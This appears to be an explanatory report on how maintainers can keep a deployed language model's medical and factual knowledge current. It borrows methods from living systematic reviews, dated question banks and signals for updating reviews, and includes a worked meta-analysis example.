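# Keeping a Deployed Language Model's Knowledge Current as Evidence Changes

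## Why a model's knowledge goes out of date, and how living reviews stay current

A large language model generates text by predicting what is likely to come next, based on an enormous body of writing that is already some months old when the model is released. After that, trials finish, journals retract papers, and professional societies rewrite their advice. A deployed model, one that people or programs are already using, keeps giving answers learned from the older text until someone updates it. Medicine faced a similar problem earlier, because published summaries of evidence also go out of date. One of its remedies is the living systematic review, a summary that its authors keep revising as new studies appear.

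In 2026 the American Academy of Pediatrics replaced its 2011 guidance on urinary tract infections in young children. It now backs antibiotic courses of seven days or fewer, according to Fitness, Health and Nutrition's *Pediatricians Just Rewrote Their Approach to Childhood UTIs* (2026). Its evidence included a pooled analysis of 12 randomised trials, in which infections came back no more often after shorter courses. The older range is seven to 14 days, which CIDRAP's *Study supports shorter antibiotic courses for kids with uncomplicated urinary tract infections* attributes to most guidelines. If a parent now asks a model how long a three-year-old should take the drug, it might still answer "ten to 14 days".

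That answer may have come from the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its output. For years, most writing on the subject recommended the longer course. Or the system may have retrieved a document, such as a hospital leaflet based on the 2011 guidance, and the model may have repeated it accurately. It is also possible that the model's input included the new guidance and the answer still failed to reflect it. A parent reading the answer cannot tell which of these happened, and each needs a different fix.

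Medical AI systems have already given outdated answers because they relied on outdated guidelines. In *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, a rheumatology chatbot told a user that no drug in the JAK inhibitor class was approved for ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. The guideline its builders had uploaded did not reflect the most recent approvals. *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI and treatment outcomes, describes an answer from the medical search tool OpenEvidence that relied on 2018 guidelines and left out newer ones.

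A model's failure to apply a new document is harder to spot. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, collected 1,709 changes between successive versions of clinical guidelines. They gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline, then asked for an updated recommendation. Of the answers from GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, 98.0% reflected the direction of the change, but only 77.9% included every clinically important part of it. Another model, GPT-5, scored the answers. Two physicians then checked 300 answers, a sample that over-represented some kinds of change, and judged 144 incomplete. Of these, 61 were clinically wrong, and the rest left something out but were consistent with the new guidance.

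### Stored knowledge and the ways to update it

Stored knowledge is what a model can answer from its weights alone, without being given a document. Developers usually state a knowledge cutoff, the date after which the training text stops. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested models on 721 multiple-choice questions written from pairs of old and new guidelines. Accuracy declined roughly in a straight line as the current guideline got newer, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. They suggest this is because older guidelines have had longer to be cited and so appear more often in the training text. The effective cutoff, where a model's knowledge thins out, can therefore fall well before the stated one.

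A model may give an outdated answer about something that changed years before its cutoff. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, tested this with 512 medical questions on which Cochrane, an international organisation that produces evidence reviews, had changed its verdict. Most of the newest verdicts dated from before 2023, early enough for the training text to include them. Eight models gave the outdated verdict between 32% and 41% of the time. A model choosing at random among the three possible verdicts (supported, refuted, not enough information) would give the outdated one a third of the time, so two other findings are better evidence. On a larger set of 16,501 questions, average scores were lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before it. The models' explanations also contained many references to old reviews, some a decade old.

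Developers have three ways to update a deployed model without training a new one from scratch. One is retrieval augmentation, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. When a question arrives, the system searches an index, which is a collection of documents, and gives the model the passages it finds along with the question. Developers can then update the system by changing the documents. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* measures the effect of supplying new guidelines to GPT-4, which is now an old model. The World Health Organization had just replaced its 2015 hepatitis B guidelines, and the researchers wrote five patient cases for which the old and new versions led to different treatment. They queried GPT-4 days after the new guidelines came out. Its answers agreed with the new guidelines 51% of the time when it relied on stored knowledge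 and 91% of the time when it was given the guidelines.

Knowledge editing changes a model's answers on chosen facts without retraining it, usually through a small calculated change to some of the weights. An edit might target the link between childhood urinary infection and "seven to 14 days". A good edit leaves unrelated answers alone, a property called locality. It should also change answers that depend on the edited fact, such as how many doses a pharmacist should supply. These further changes are called ripple effects. The method best suits swapping one value for another, but many guideline changes are of other kinds. Among the 1,709 changes that Zeng and colleagues collected, 541 added a new recommendation, 268 altered a dose, schedule or threshold, and only 73 replaced one piece of advice outright with another. Sometimes a guideline change supplies no new fact to write in. *Dense Clinical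 Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the case of sacituzumab govitecan, a cancer drug that European urologists recommended considering in their 2024 guideline. The updated guideline still recounts the drug's history but no longer presents it as a recommended option.

Continual fine-tuning means training the released model further, in repeated rounds, on newer text. Developers can train it on whole guidelines without listing the facts that changed, but they have less control over what the model learns and forgets. Each round may change any of the weights, and the model can lose older knowledge that is still sound as it gains new knowledge, so developers have to test it again after every round.

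Many models in use in 2026 can also search the web, which is retrieval augmentation with the whole internet as the index. This helps with questions that clearly call for fresh information. A question about a child's antibiotics may not seem to need a search, and a model that doesn't search answers from its weights. When it does search, the old advice is still online, often on more pages than the new. Guan and colleagues connected GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 to two sets of search tools, and the change in accuracy on current guidelines ranged from a loss of 3.15 percentage points to a gain of 5.6. In one failure, the system retrieved the right guideline, but a web search added other documents, and the researchers blame the conflict between them. Newer models may search better, but their results will still conflict as long as old and new advice are both online. Such conflicts can lead to opposite errors,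 and *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) warns both of models that persist with outdated training knowledge and of models that defer too readily to a flawed document.

### How medicine summarises evidence, and how fast the summaries age

A systematic review answers a question fixed in advance. Reviewers search for all the relevant studies, judge how trustworthy each one is, and combine the findings. If the studies measured comparable things, the reviewers may also run a meta-analysis, which pools the numbers into one estimate. The American College of Cardiology's *Beta-Blockers Failed to Reduce Death, MI or HF* (2025) reports a typical meta-analysis. Researchers pooled individual data from five trials on 17,801 patients who had recently had a heart attack but whose hearts still pumped normally. About half had received a beta-blocker, a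 drug that slows the heart, and the drug did not reduce deaths, further heart attacks or heart failure.

Reviewers then rate how certain the combined evidence is, usually with GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluations), which has four levels from high to very low. The rating concerns the evidence as a whole, so even a large apparent benefit can be very uncertain. A professional society or health authority then weighs benefits against harms and issues a clinical guideline recommending what clinicians should do. Each step takes time. American guidelines published earlier in 2025, before the results of the largest of the five beta-blocker trials were published, still gave the drugs the strongest class of recommendation after a heart attack. A model can therefore match the current guideline exactly and still be behind the evidence.

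*How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (Shojania et al., 2007), the best-known study of the question, followed 100 reviews of drugs, devices and procedures published between 1995 and 2005 and looked for signals that they needed updating. A signal could be a result that gained or lost statistical significance, an effect that changed in size by at least half, or a qualitative change such as new information about harm. The median time to a signal was 5.5 years, but 23% of the reviews had one within two years of publication, 15% within one year, and 7% by the time they were published.

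That last figure is less odd than it looks, because a review's evidence stops at the date of its last search, and writing, refereeing and publication come afterwards. Measured from the end of the search, only 4% of reviews had a signal within a year. A model's release date similarly makes its knowledge look more current than it is, since its training text ended earlier. The study is old, and its authors judged the need for updates without consulting specialists in each field, but *Updating a review* (Cumpston and Flemyng, 2024), in Cochrane's handbook, still uses its figures. As a rough cross-check, Vladika and colleagues found that the verdict changed for 512 (a third) of the 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once. The share across all reviews is probably lower, because teams presumably return first to questions whose answers they expect to change.

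One of those 512 questions concerns the same illness as the Academy's new guidance. It asks whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeat urinary infections in children. In 2011 the reviewers said that large, properly randomised studies were needed to answer it. By 2019 they concluded that the drugs may reduce the risk, but that the benefit may be small and doctors must weigh it against microbial resistance. A review team has to watch only one such question, but a deployed model answers all of them, so even if each answer goes out of date slowly, some will be out of date in almost any month.

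### Living systematic reviews

Cochrane's founders wanted a library of trial overviews that authors would update as new data became available. Cochrane (2019) acknowledges in its guidance on living reviews that this proved impossible in practice, with reviews often taking more than a year to complete and updates being infrequent. Living systematic reviews were an attempt to achieve the original aim for a limited set of questions. Cochrane issued interim guidance in April 2017 and published five pilot reviews during 2017 and 2018. It released the first full version of the guidance in December 2019, after an evaluation found the approach feasible and acceptable to the people doing the work.

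The guidance defines a living systematic review as one that is "continually updated, incorporating relevant new evidence as it becomes available". The team searches the main databases every month, adds important new evidence under rules written in advance, and tells readers the review's current status, including any evidence it has found but not yet added. The methods for judging and combining studies are the same as in any other Cochrane review. "Living" describes how a team maintains a review, and the team can start or stop maintaining a review this way.

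Cochrane requires a living review to meet three conditions. The question must be a priority for decision-makers. The existing evidence must be uncertain, because another trial is unlikely to change a conclusion that already has a high GRADE rating. New studies that could change the answer must also be on the way, which a team can check in trial registries. The conditions exist because monthly work is expensive, and many living reviews never publish more than one update.

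Guideline developers have since adopted the same approach. The Australian Living Evidence Consortium's *The Living Guidelines Handbook* (2022) gives the working standard as a search for new evidence every three months and updated recommendations every six. The consortium updates individual recommendations without revising the rest of the guideline. Australia's living guideline on COVID-19 care had reached version 57 by 2022.

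### Why a model is harder to maintain than a review

All of this maintenance relies on a review being a document. The team can list its claims, and a reader can trace any conclusion back to the included trials and the search that found them. When a new trial appears, the team can see which conclusion it bears on. When a journal retracts a trial for fabricated data, the team can remove it from the analysis and report how the result changed.

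Nobody can read a model's weights in this way. They contain no entry for childhood urinary infections, no date for the model's answer and no reference to the text it came from, and a single weight contributes to many unrelated answers. Researchers can seldom check the training text instead, because most developers do not fully disclose it. Vladika and colleagues could check it for OLMo 2, a model with open training data, and found that the titles of older Cochrane reviews appeared there more often than those of newer ones. This makes it plausible that older findings influenced the model more, but title counts cannot be used to identify the passage behind any particular answer.

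Asking a model questions gives at best a patchy inventory of what it knows. Guan and colleagues took topics with exactly two guideline versions and asked models whether they agreed with the old and the new recommendation as of each year from 2000 to 2026. If a model stored its claims as a dated list, its answers would switch once, in the year of the update. GPT-5's answers switched at the right point for 3.64% of the topics and followed no coherent pattern for 78.18%. People who maintain a model's stored knowledge therefore have to work from a sample of questions, and they can miss an outdated answer because nobody thought to ask for it. A retrieval system's index is easier to maintain, because its documents can be listed, dated and removed, much as a review team does with its studies. However, the model that reads those documents still has knowledge stored in its weights, which may be out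 of date.

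## Watching for new evidence and for outdated answers

Surveillance means checking regularly for new, changed or withdrawn evidence, and for answers that have become outdated. People who maintain a deployed model need to follow the literature to learn what the right answer is now, and question the model to find out whether it already gives that answer.

### The routine of a living review

A living review team saves its database searches and reruns them on a schedule. It also checks trial registers, where researchers list trials before there are results. Team members screen the new records by title and abstract, then read the full text of those that look relevant. They decide later whether an eligible study is important enough to change the review.

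*Feasibility and acceptability of living systematic reviews* (Millard, Synnot and colleagues, 2019) followed six teams that piloted this routine in 2017 and 2018. The three Cochrane teams searched databases every month and checked slower sources, such as conference proceedings, every six months. A team reviewing the effects of Zika virus searched three databases daily, and two teams working on brain injury searched every three months.

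Teams also log their searches, even when they find nothing. One Cochrane team, reviewing blood-thinning drugs for people with cancer, published a monthly notice with the date of the search, any new studies and its plans. During the pilot, it issued ten notices for one review without republishing the review itself. Without the notices, readers of the unchanged review couldn't tell whether the team had found nothing or had stopped searching.

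De Silva, Turner and McDonald (2025), in *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews*, examined 20 reviews that Cochrane still labelled as living in June 2023. Only one gave readers access to evidence identified after publication. An author of another review told them that it needed no further updates, but added that "there is no way to show that".

The work is modest when the question is narrow. In the pilots, teams screened between three and 300 records a month. Authors spent between five minutes and 32 hours a month on each review, depending on how much there was to screen and whether they were republishing. Frequent searching takes somewhat more time than searching once. *LOCATE*, a year-long comparison of search methods for living reviews, estimated 17.1 hours of screening for monthly automated searches and 12.4 hours for a single full search at the end of the year. Part of the difference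 came from the 187 duplicates that the monthly searches returned.

New evidence can arrive faster than a team can review it. Heron, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2023) describe their review of COVID-19 infections without symptoms in *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive*. Their first search, in March 2020, returned 89 records to screen, and their search in February 2021 returned 4,213. The core team of seven couldn't keep up and recruited 20 volunteers. In November 2022 the researchers found 97 other living reviews on COVID-19, only 34 of which had ever published an update.

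Australia's COVID-19 guideline team had one information specialist check for new evidence daily for three years. *Designing, refining and reflecting on 3 years of daily evidence surveillance* (McDonald and Turner, 2024) describes how the specialist spent each morning checking overnight alerts from the PubMed database, new preprints (papers posted before peer review), the COVID-19 pages of the main journals, announcements from large trials and a feed of retractions. This took about 15 hours a week in 2020 and 2021, and three hours a week by 2023. Daily surveillance was feasible largely because the guideline covered only treatment, so the specialist could concentrate on randomised trials, which are easy to search for. Outside an emergency, daily checks are unnecessary. McDonald and Turner found monthly surveillance "more than adequate" for the living stroke guidelines.

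The Cochrane reviews fell behind mainly because of delays and lapses, and much less because their searches missed trials. De Silva and colleagues checked 16 of them against the Australian team's list and found 119 trials the reviews could have included but hadn't, about as many as the 118 they had already dealt with. Only one of the 119 had appeared before its review's last search. Nearly all the others came out while a review was waiting for publication or afterwards. Review authors blamed editorial delays, lost funding, waning commitment and the burden of screening.

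No team could run such searches for every question that a general-purpose model answers. The Australian team had a smaller version of this problem, and relied on living reviews maintained by other groups for questions that randomised trials alone were unlikely to settle. People who maintain a model can similarly follow new versions of guidelines and reviews across medicine, and search for individual trials only on the few topics where an outdated answer would do the most harm.

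### Screening by machine

Language models can now do much of the screening. Recall, the share of relevant studies a screener keeps, matters most because a wrongly discarded study may never be seen again. Specificity, the share of irrelevant records the screener discards, determines how much reading time it saves.

Homiar, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model*, tested GPT-4o at screening records for a living review of drugs for anhedonia, a loss of pleasure, in people with depression. They refined their instructions on 1,045 records that people had already screened, then applied them to the other 11,939 and to two later updates. The model kept every study that was eventually included in the review. It would have cut the number of records people had to screen by 66% in the original review, and by 79% and 86% in the updates. It discarded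 25 papers from the original search and five from the second update that human screeners had wanted to read in full, but none of these were included in the review. The updates contained only three eligible studies in total, so keeping all three is weak evidence that the model reliably catches eligible studies in updates.

Other tests have gone less well. In *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026), a system built on the open model gpt-oss-120b screened studies on seven pathogens and kept only 72% of the relevant ones. Results also depend heavily on the prompt. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* tested 515 prompts on Llama and Mistral models, and recall averaged 83.6% but varied widely. Discarding more irrelevant records saves time but can mean missing more relevant ones. In *Optimal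 large language models to screen citations for systematic reviews*, GPT-4o discarded 97% of the irrelevant records but kept only 85% of the relevant ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet discarded 80% and kept 94%.

People miss studies too, which is why reviews commonly use two screeners. Aigner, Ganzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing supervised machine learning and large language models in title-abstract screening*, cite a recall of 86% and a specificity of 79% for a person working alone. Across six reviews, a small Llama model matched that recall on average but let through more irrelevant records. On these figures, a model could reasonably replace one of the two screeners. Replacing both is harder to justify unless the team has tested the model on records from its own review, as Homiar and colleagues did. Newer models were available by late 2026 and may well miss fewer studies.

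### A bank of dated questions

To check a model for outdated answers, maintainers need a bank of questions whose answers they know have changed. Each record in the bank should hold the claim, its source, the dates between which it was valid, and the answer it replaced. The record below uses two Spanish guidelines on rectal cancer that Guan and colleagues compared.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | A patient with localised rectal cancer has a well-documented complete response to treatment given before surgery. Should doctors offer "watch and wait" in place of an operation? |
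| Claim | Yes, they should present it as an option, because cancer outcomes are comparable to those of surgery. |
| Source | 2025 guideline of the Spanish Society of Medical Oncology and two partner groups |
| Valid | From 2025; no end date yet |
| Answer it replaced | No formal recommendation. Reserve watch and wait for clinical trials and individually selected patients. |
| Source and dates of the replaced answer | 2021 guideline from the same groups; 2021 to 2025 |

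Without the replaced answer, maintainers can count wrong answers but can't tell how many are outdated. The dates let them use one record to ask both what the guideline recommends now and what it recommended in 2022.

To build their test, TempoMed-Bench, Guan and colleagues began with 23,195 papers that looked like guidelines from PubMed Central, a free archive. A language model traced the earlier versions of each one, which gave 3,411 chains of successive guidelines. Where the full texts were available, a model listed what had changed, and another removed any pair of old and new recommendations that did not concern the same decision for the same patients. A model then turned each remaining change into a multiple-choice question, which gave 721 questions. The options were the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible recommendations that matched neither, and "I don't know".

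GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 did best of the 14 models tested, each choosing the current recommendation about 71% of the time. GPT-5 chose the outdated one 15% of the time and one of the two decoys 3% of the time. A model guessing at random would pick a decoy twice as often as the outdated answer, so GPT-5's errors came mostly from outdated knowledge. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B chose the outdated answer 25% of the time and a decoy 14% of the time, which suggests that more of its errors were guesses.

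When asked what the older guideline had recommended, models were only 25% to 54% as accurate as they were on current recommendations. A doctor reading old records may need to know the older recommendation to understand why a colleague chose a treatment.

Search helped models more with older guidelines than with current ones. With one set of search tools, GPT-5's accuracy on older guidelines rose from 37.7% to 51.9%, so it was still wrong about half the time. On current guidelines, search raised or lowered accuracy by only a few points. Without search, GPT-5 scored 79.7% on current guidelines, nine points higher than in the main test. The main test also used reordered versions of each question, which may explain the gap. If so, the way questions were presented affected GPT-5's accuracy on current guidelines more than search did.

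A bank built this way probably still contains some mistakes, because language models did the extracting, checking and writing. The strict matching also excluded new recommendations with no counterpart in the older guideline, although such additions made up nearly a third of the changes that Zeng and colleagues collected. The questions also name the society and year of the guideline. A parent asking about antibiotics would not mention these details, and including them can change the answer a great deal.

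### Lacking the new answer, or defaulting to the old one

On 1 July 2025, Vietnam reduced its provinces from 63 to 34, abolished all 696 districts and replaced 10,035 wards and communes with 3,321. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) uses this reform to test how models handle a large update. The reform suits this test because its date is exact, official tables give the correct answers, and places it did not change can serve as controls. The dataset has 7,995 questions, and where an answer changed, the record nearly always includes the old answer.

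Phan and Nguyen also asked 67 models a smaller set of questions in three wordings. The plain version asked which province an old address was in. The second opened with "as of" and named a month after the reform, and the third opened with "after the 2025 reorganisation". They counted a model as knowing the reform if it gave the new province at least half the time when the question mentioned the reorganisation.

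Of the 20 models that passed, 14 named only the new province in at most 11% of their answers to the plain question. Most of the errors named only the old province, without indicating that anything had changed. When the question included a date, six of the 20 gave the new province every time.

A plain question therefore can't show whether a model that gives the old province lacks knowledge of the reform or has learned about it but still defaults to the old map. A model that lacks the knowledge will usually give the old province however the question is worded. Of the 26 models that the researchers ran on their own or rented machines, 25 named the new province in at most 5% of cases under any wording. A model that lacks the knowledge needs new documents or further training, whereas one that defaults to the old map may only need a date in the question.

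Naming the change in the question can mislead in the other direction, because it gives away part of the answer. MiniMax-M3, which had failed a test of whether it knew about the reform, went from 0% to 43% once the question mentioned a reorganisation, probably by guessing which neighbour a province had merged with. When the question included only a date, MiniMax-M3 and two other models with the same pattern stayed at 8% or below. Phan and Nguyen therefore treat the dated wording as the better measure. A question bank for a deployed model should include both a plain and a dated form of each question. The plain form measures what users get, and the gap between the two shows how much of the problem comes from the model defaulting to the old answer when it knows the new one.

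The question bank also needs questions about facts that have not changed, to detect when a model wrongly changes its answers to them. When a prompt included a date or mentioned the reform, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 began placing unaffected wards in neighbouring provinces, and their accuracy on those wards fell by about 20 points.

Telling a model today's date does not reliably prevent outdated answers. Products often put the date in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's question. With step-by-step reasoning off, 10 of 12 models given the date this way still named only the old province in 68% to 100% of their answers. With reasoning on and "as of" in the question itself, seven of eight models never gave that answer. Muse-Glimmer-30B normally receives the date from the template that wraps each conversation. It answered 55% of the plain questions correctly with that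 date and 9% without it. Maintainers should therefore test the product as users receive it, with its usual prompt and tools.

Scoring rules can obscure what a model knows as much as the wording of a question can. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 2% on the plain question under the strict rule, which accepts only answers that give the new province alone. But 70% of its answers gave the old province and then explained the change, which is far more useful to a reader than the old name alone. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 gave the new province alone about half the time, so the tendency to default to the old one may be weakening in some newer models.

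A question that names an abolished district may prompt a model to give the old province. Phan and Nguyen checked this by asking about wards under their new names, choosing names that had also existed before the reform. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 then mostly gave the new province first, so the district names seem to have prompted their old answers. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of the names. Provinces are simpler than treatment advice, and the study can't show how often a model that knows a new guideline still answers from the old one.

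Models with knowledge of the reform also handled conflicting documents better. When given an old and a new passage together, seven small models without that knowledge gave outdated answers 14% to 30% of the time. Five models with it did so at most 5% of the time, though they also differed from the small models in size or developer.

### How often to ask, and when the bank goes out of date

No measurements establish how often maintainers should question a deployed model, but the review teams' experience suggests starting with once a month. Maintainers should also run the bank whenever they change the weights, the system prompt, the index or the search tools, and test any new record as soon as they add it. The monthly run is worth keeping even when they have changed nothing, because a provider can alter a hosted model without changing its name. Like the review teams, they should log every run,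 including those that find no change.

A small drop from one month to the next may be noise. Phan and Nguyen asked four models the same 80 questions three times, and overall scores moved by up to 10 points. They calculate that a set this size can detect only differences of roughly 20 points or more, partly because answers about wards in the same old province tend to be right or wrong together. Answers to questions from the same guideline probably do the same, so 80 questions from eight guidelines would give less information than one question from each of 80 guidelines.

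The question bank also goes out of date. Between April and September 2026, Vietnam turned three provinces into centrally run cities and reclassified 22 communes, so the stored answers to four ViAdminShift questions are now correct only for July 2025. TempoMed-Bench can have the same problem. When a medical society issues its next guideline, the option marked as current becomes outdated, and a model that has learned the new guideline will lose marks.

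Maintainers can avoid this by giving the old record an end date and opening a new one that lists the former answer as the replaced answer. They should also keep each released version of the bank unchanged, as Phan and Nguyen plan to do, so that they can still interpret earlier scores. Published questions may enter the training text of later models and raise their scores without making their other answers more current. Keeping some questions private and writing new ones as guidelines change would reduce that risk.

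## Deciding whether new evidence warrants an update

Most new evidence found through surveillance should not lead to an update. A new trial may only confirm earlier findings, or it may concern a treatment doctors no longer use. Since about 2001, researchers have been developing ways to tell which findings matter, and they have tested a few of these on real reviews. Nobody seems to have tested update triggers on a deployed model, so people who maintain models have to adapt what review teams have learned.

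When continual updating proved impossible, Cochrane asked for each review to be updated every two years. *A multicomponent decision tool for prioritising the updating of systematic reviews* (Takwoingi, Hopewell and colleagues, 2013) reported that only about a fifth of reviews kept to that schedule. Cochrane now updates reviews according to need and priority, so someone has to judge each one separately.

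### The 2016 framework

In 2014 Cochrane brought together review authors, editors, statisticians and guideline developers to agree on how to decide whether a systematic review needs updating. *When and how to update systematic reviews* (Garner, Hopewell and colleagues, 2016) presents the resulting three-step framework.

The team first checks that the question still matters and that the review was sound. After a 2001 Cochrane review, the World Health Organization recommended a new formula for oral rehydration salts. Countries worldwide adopted it, so comparing it with the old formula no longer matters. Whether vitamin C prevents colds still matters because the public keeps asking, even though more than 29 trials have found little or no effect. Citations and downloads give a rough idea of demand. If the review's methods were poor, the panel advises against updating it, but a team that still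 needs an answer can start again with a new protocol.

Next, the team looks for new studies, new information about old studies (including retractions) and new methods. Better methods can make an old conclusion more useful. A review of iron supplements in places with malaria reported "no significant difference" between iron and placebo, which could mean that iron was safe or that the trials were too small to detect harm. An update that added GRADE ratings concluded with high certainty that iron does not cause extra cases of malaria.

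Finally, the team judges whether including the new material would change the review's findings or its credibility. Credibility alone can justify an update. For example, the results of a trial of two million children matched an existing review's finding that deworming programmes have little or no effect, but the team still updated the review because readers would have distrusted it if it left out such a large trial.

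The framework is an agreement among experts, and the panel found that "mechanical rules appear unworkable". But several groups have tried to make the last step more systematic.

### The Ottawa signals

The 5.5-year median described earlier is based on a list of signals that a conclusion may be out of date, drawn up by researchers in Ottawa. *A surveillance system to assess the need for updating systematic reviews* (Ahmadzai, Newberry and colleagues, 2013) gives nine. Several depend on a "pivotal" trial, meaning one that appeared in a leading general medical journal or had at least three times as many participants as the largest trial in the review.

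| Signal | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Opposing findings | A pivotal trial, or a review or guideline with at least one new trial, contradicts the old conclusion, for example by finding an "effective" treatment ineffective |
| Substantial harm | Evidence of the same standard shows harm that calls the treatment into question or could affect clinical decisions |
| Superior new treatment | Evidence of the same standard shows that another treatment is significantly better or safer |
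| Important change in effectiveness | The treatment works noticeably better or worse than the review concluded, short of opposing findings |
| Expansion of treatment | The treatment now has a clinically important wider use, such as in a new group of patients |
| Important caveat | New evidence adds a condition or warning that matters in practice |
| Opposing findings from a weaker source | A non-pivotal trial or a conflicting meta-analysis contradicts the old conclusion |
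| Change in statistical significance | Adding the new data makes a non-significant pooled result significant, or the reverse |
| Change in effect size | Adding the new data changes the relative effect by at least 50% |

The first seven signals are qualitative, and the last two are quantitative. Ahmadzai and colleagues combined them with expert opinion and official safety alerts to monitor 24 reviews for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. They rated two reviews as high priority for updating, five as medium and 17 as low. Neither the age of the last search nor the number of new studies reliably indicated which reviews needed updating. A single outdated conclusion could make a review high priority if acting on it might harm patients.

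It is hard to check whether such signals predict real changes, because teams rarely update a review that shows no signal and so rarely learn what they missed. *Assessment of a method to detect signals for updating systematic reviews* (Shekelle, Motala and colleagues, 2014) got around this by comparing the researchers' 2009 predictions with the conclusions of full updates of nine reviews. The agency had commissioned these updates, including some for reviews the researchers had rated low priority. Their method, developed at the research organisation RAND, relied on short literature searches and expert opinion, so the study does not test the two quantitative signals on their own.

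The researchers could match 127 conclusions between the old and new versions. They had marked 85 of these as still valid, and 83 of those predictions had good agreement with the updates. Their warnings were less accurate, with good agreement for only 22 of the 42 conclusions they had flagged as possibly, probably or definitely out of date. They reported "good or fair" agreement for 99% of predictions, but this standard was lenient, because a "possibly out of date" flag counted as fair even if nothing substantial had changed. The method seems better at identifying conclusions that a team can leave alone than ones that will change. The study was also small, and the researchers judged their own predictions.

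Takwoingi and colleagues instead estimate the probability that an update will change a review's conclusions. They use the number of new trials and their statistical weight relative to the old ones, and suggest updating when the probability reaches around 50%. A Cochrane group piloted their tool on 21 reviews of lung conditions and, in five days, identified eight to update. When Takwoingi and colleagues applied the tool to two past updates, it gave 96% for a review of ibuprofen whose conclusions did change and 45% for one whose conclusions did not. These two cases only illustrate the method, and the researchers warn that prediction models usually perform better on the data used to build them than on new data.

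*A Comparison of Statistical Methods for Identifying Out-of-Date Systematic Reviews* found that several purely statistical methods often identified different reviews as out of date. None of these methods accounts for a new harm or a better alternative treatment.

### A worked example

To see how the quantitative signals work, suppose three trials have compared a drug with a placebo for preventing heart attacks. Each reports an odds ratio, which is the odds of a heart attack with the drug divided by the odds with the placebo, so a value below 1 favours the drug. Statisticians pool the logarithms of these ratios, because on that scale a halving and a doubling are the same distance from no effect. Each trial also has a standard error, which measures its uncertainty and is smaller for larger trials.

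*Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), in Cochrane's handbook, describes the inverse-variance method, which takes a weighted average of trial results. Each trial's weight is 1 divided by the square of its standard error, so a trial with half the standard error of another counts four times as much.

| Trial | Log odds ratio | Standard error | Weight | Weight × log odds ratio |
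|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.40 | 0.20 | 25.0 | −10.00 |
| B | −0.20 | 0.25 | 16.0 | −3.20 |
| C | −0.30 | 0.30 | 11.1 | −3.33 |
| **A to C** | | | **52.1** | **−16.53** |
| D (new) | +0.05 | 0.10 | 100.0 | +5.00 |
| **A to D** | | | **152.1** | **−11.53** |

For the first three trials, the pooled log odds ratio is −16.53 ÷ 52.1, or −0.317. Its standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the total weight, or 0.139. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of this estimate. Converting from logarithms gives an odds ratio of 0.73, with an interval from 0.56 to 0.96. The result is statistically significant because the interval excludes 1. The drug appears to cut the odds of a heart attack by 27%.

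Trial D then finds almost no effect. It carries two-thirds of the total weight and moves the pooled odds ratio to 0.93 (0.79 to 1.09). The interval now includes 1, so the result is no longer statistically significant. The reduction in the odds has shrunk from 27% to 7%, a fall of nearly three-quarters. These two changes trigger both quantitative signals. If heart attacks were about equally common in all four trials, D would have roughly four times as many participants as A, which would make it pivotal and could also trigger the signal for opposing findings.

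This calculation uses a fixed-effect analysis, which treats all four trials as measuring the same effect. A random-effects analysis allows the true effect to vary between trials and gives small trials relatively more weight. Its simplest version gives an odds ratio of 0.86 (0.67 to 1.10) for the four trials. The result still loses significance, but the reduction in the odds is now 14%, which is 49% smaller than before the new trial and just misses the threshold for change. On the log scale, the change is 53%, which meets the threshold. A team that uses these signals should choose its method and scale before the new trial arrives.

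The signals also don't determine what the new conclusion should be. An interval from 0.79 to 1.09 is consistent with a worthwhile benefit or with none. The data support something closer to "any benefit is probably smaller than earlier trials suggested", so it would be a mistake to replace "the drug prevents heart attacks" with "the drug does not work".

### False alarms from repeated testing

By convention, a result is statistically significant if a useless treatment would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. A team that tests a useless treatment once therefore has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Testing again after each new trial raises that chance, although the risks don't simply add up because successive tests share most of their data. If the data arrive in equal batches, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 8% after two tests, 14% after five and 19% after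 ten, a number of tests that a living review can reach quickly.

Supporters of sequential methods, which adjust for repeated looks at the data, argue that most meta-analyses have too few participants to settle the question, so each update is like an interim look at a trial that is still running (summarised in Cochrane, 2017). In trial sequential analysis, reviewers calculate how many participants a single conclusive trial would need, then increase that number to allow for differences between trials. Until the meta-analysis reaches that size, a result has to pass a stricter test.

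Suppose the team in the example had wanted a 90% chance of detecting a true odds ratio of 0.73. The first three trials supply about half the information needed. At that point, a common rule requires a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if the drug does nothing) below about 0.003, but the three trials together give 0.022. Under that rule, the team would have called the benefit unproven, and trial D would have surprised them less.

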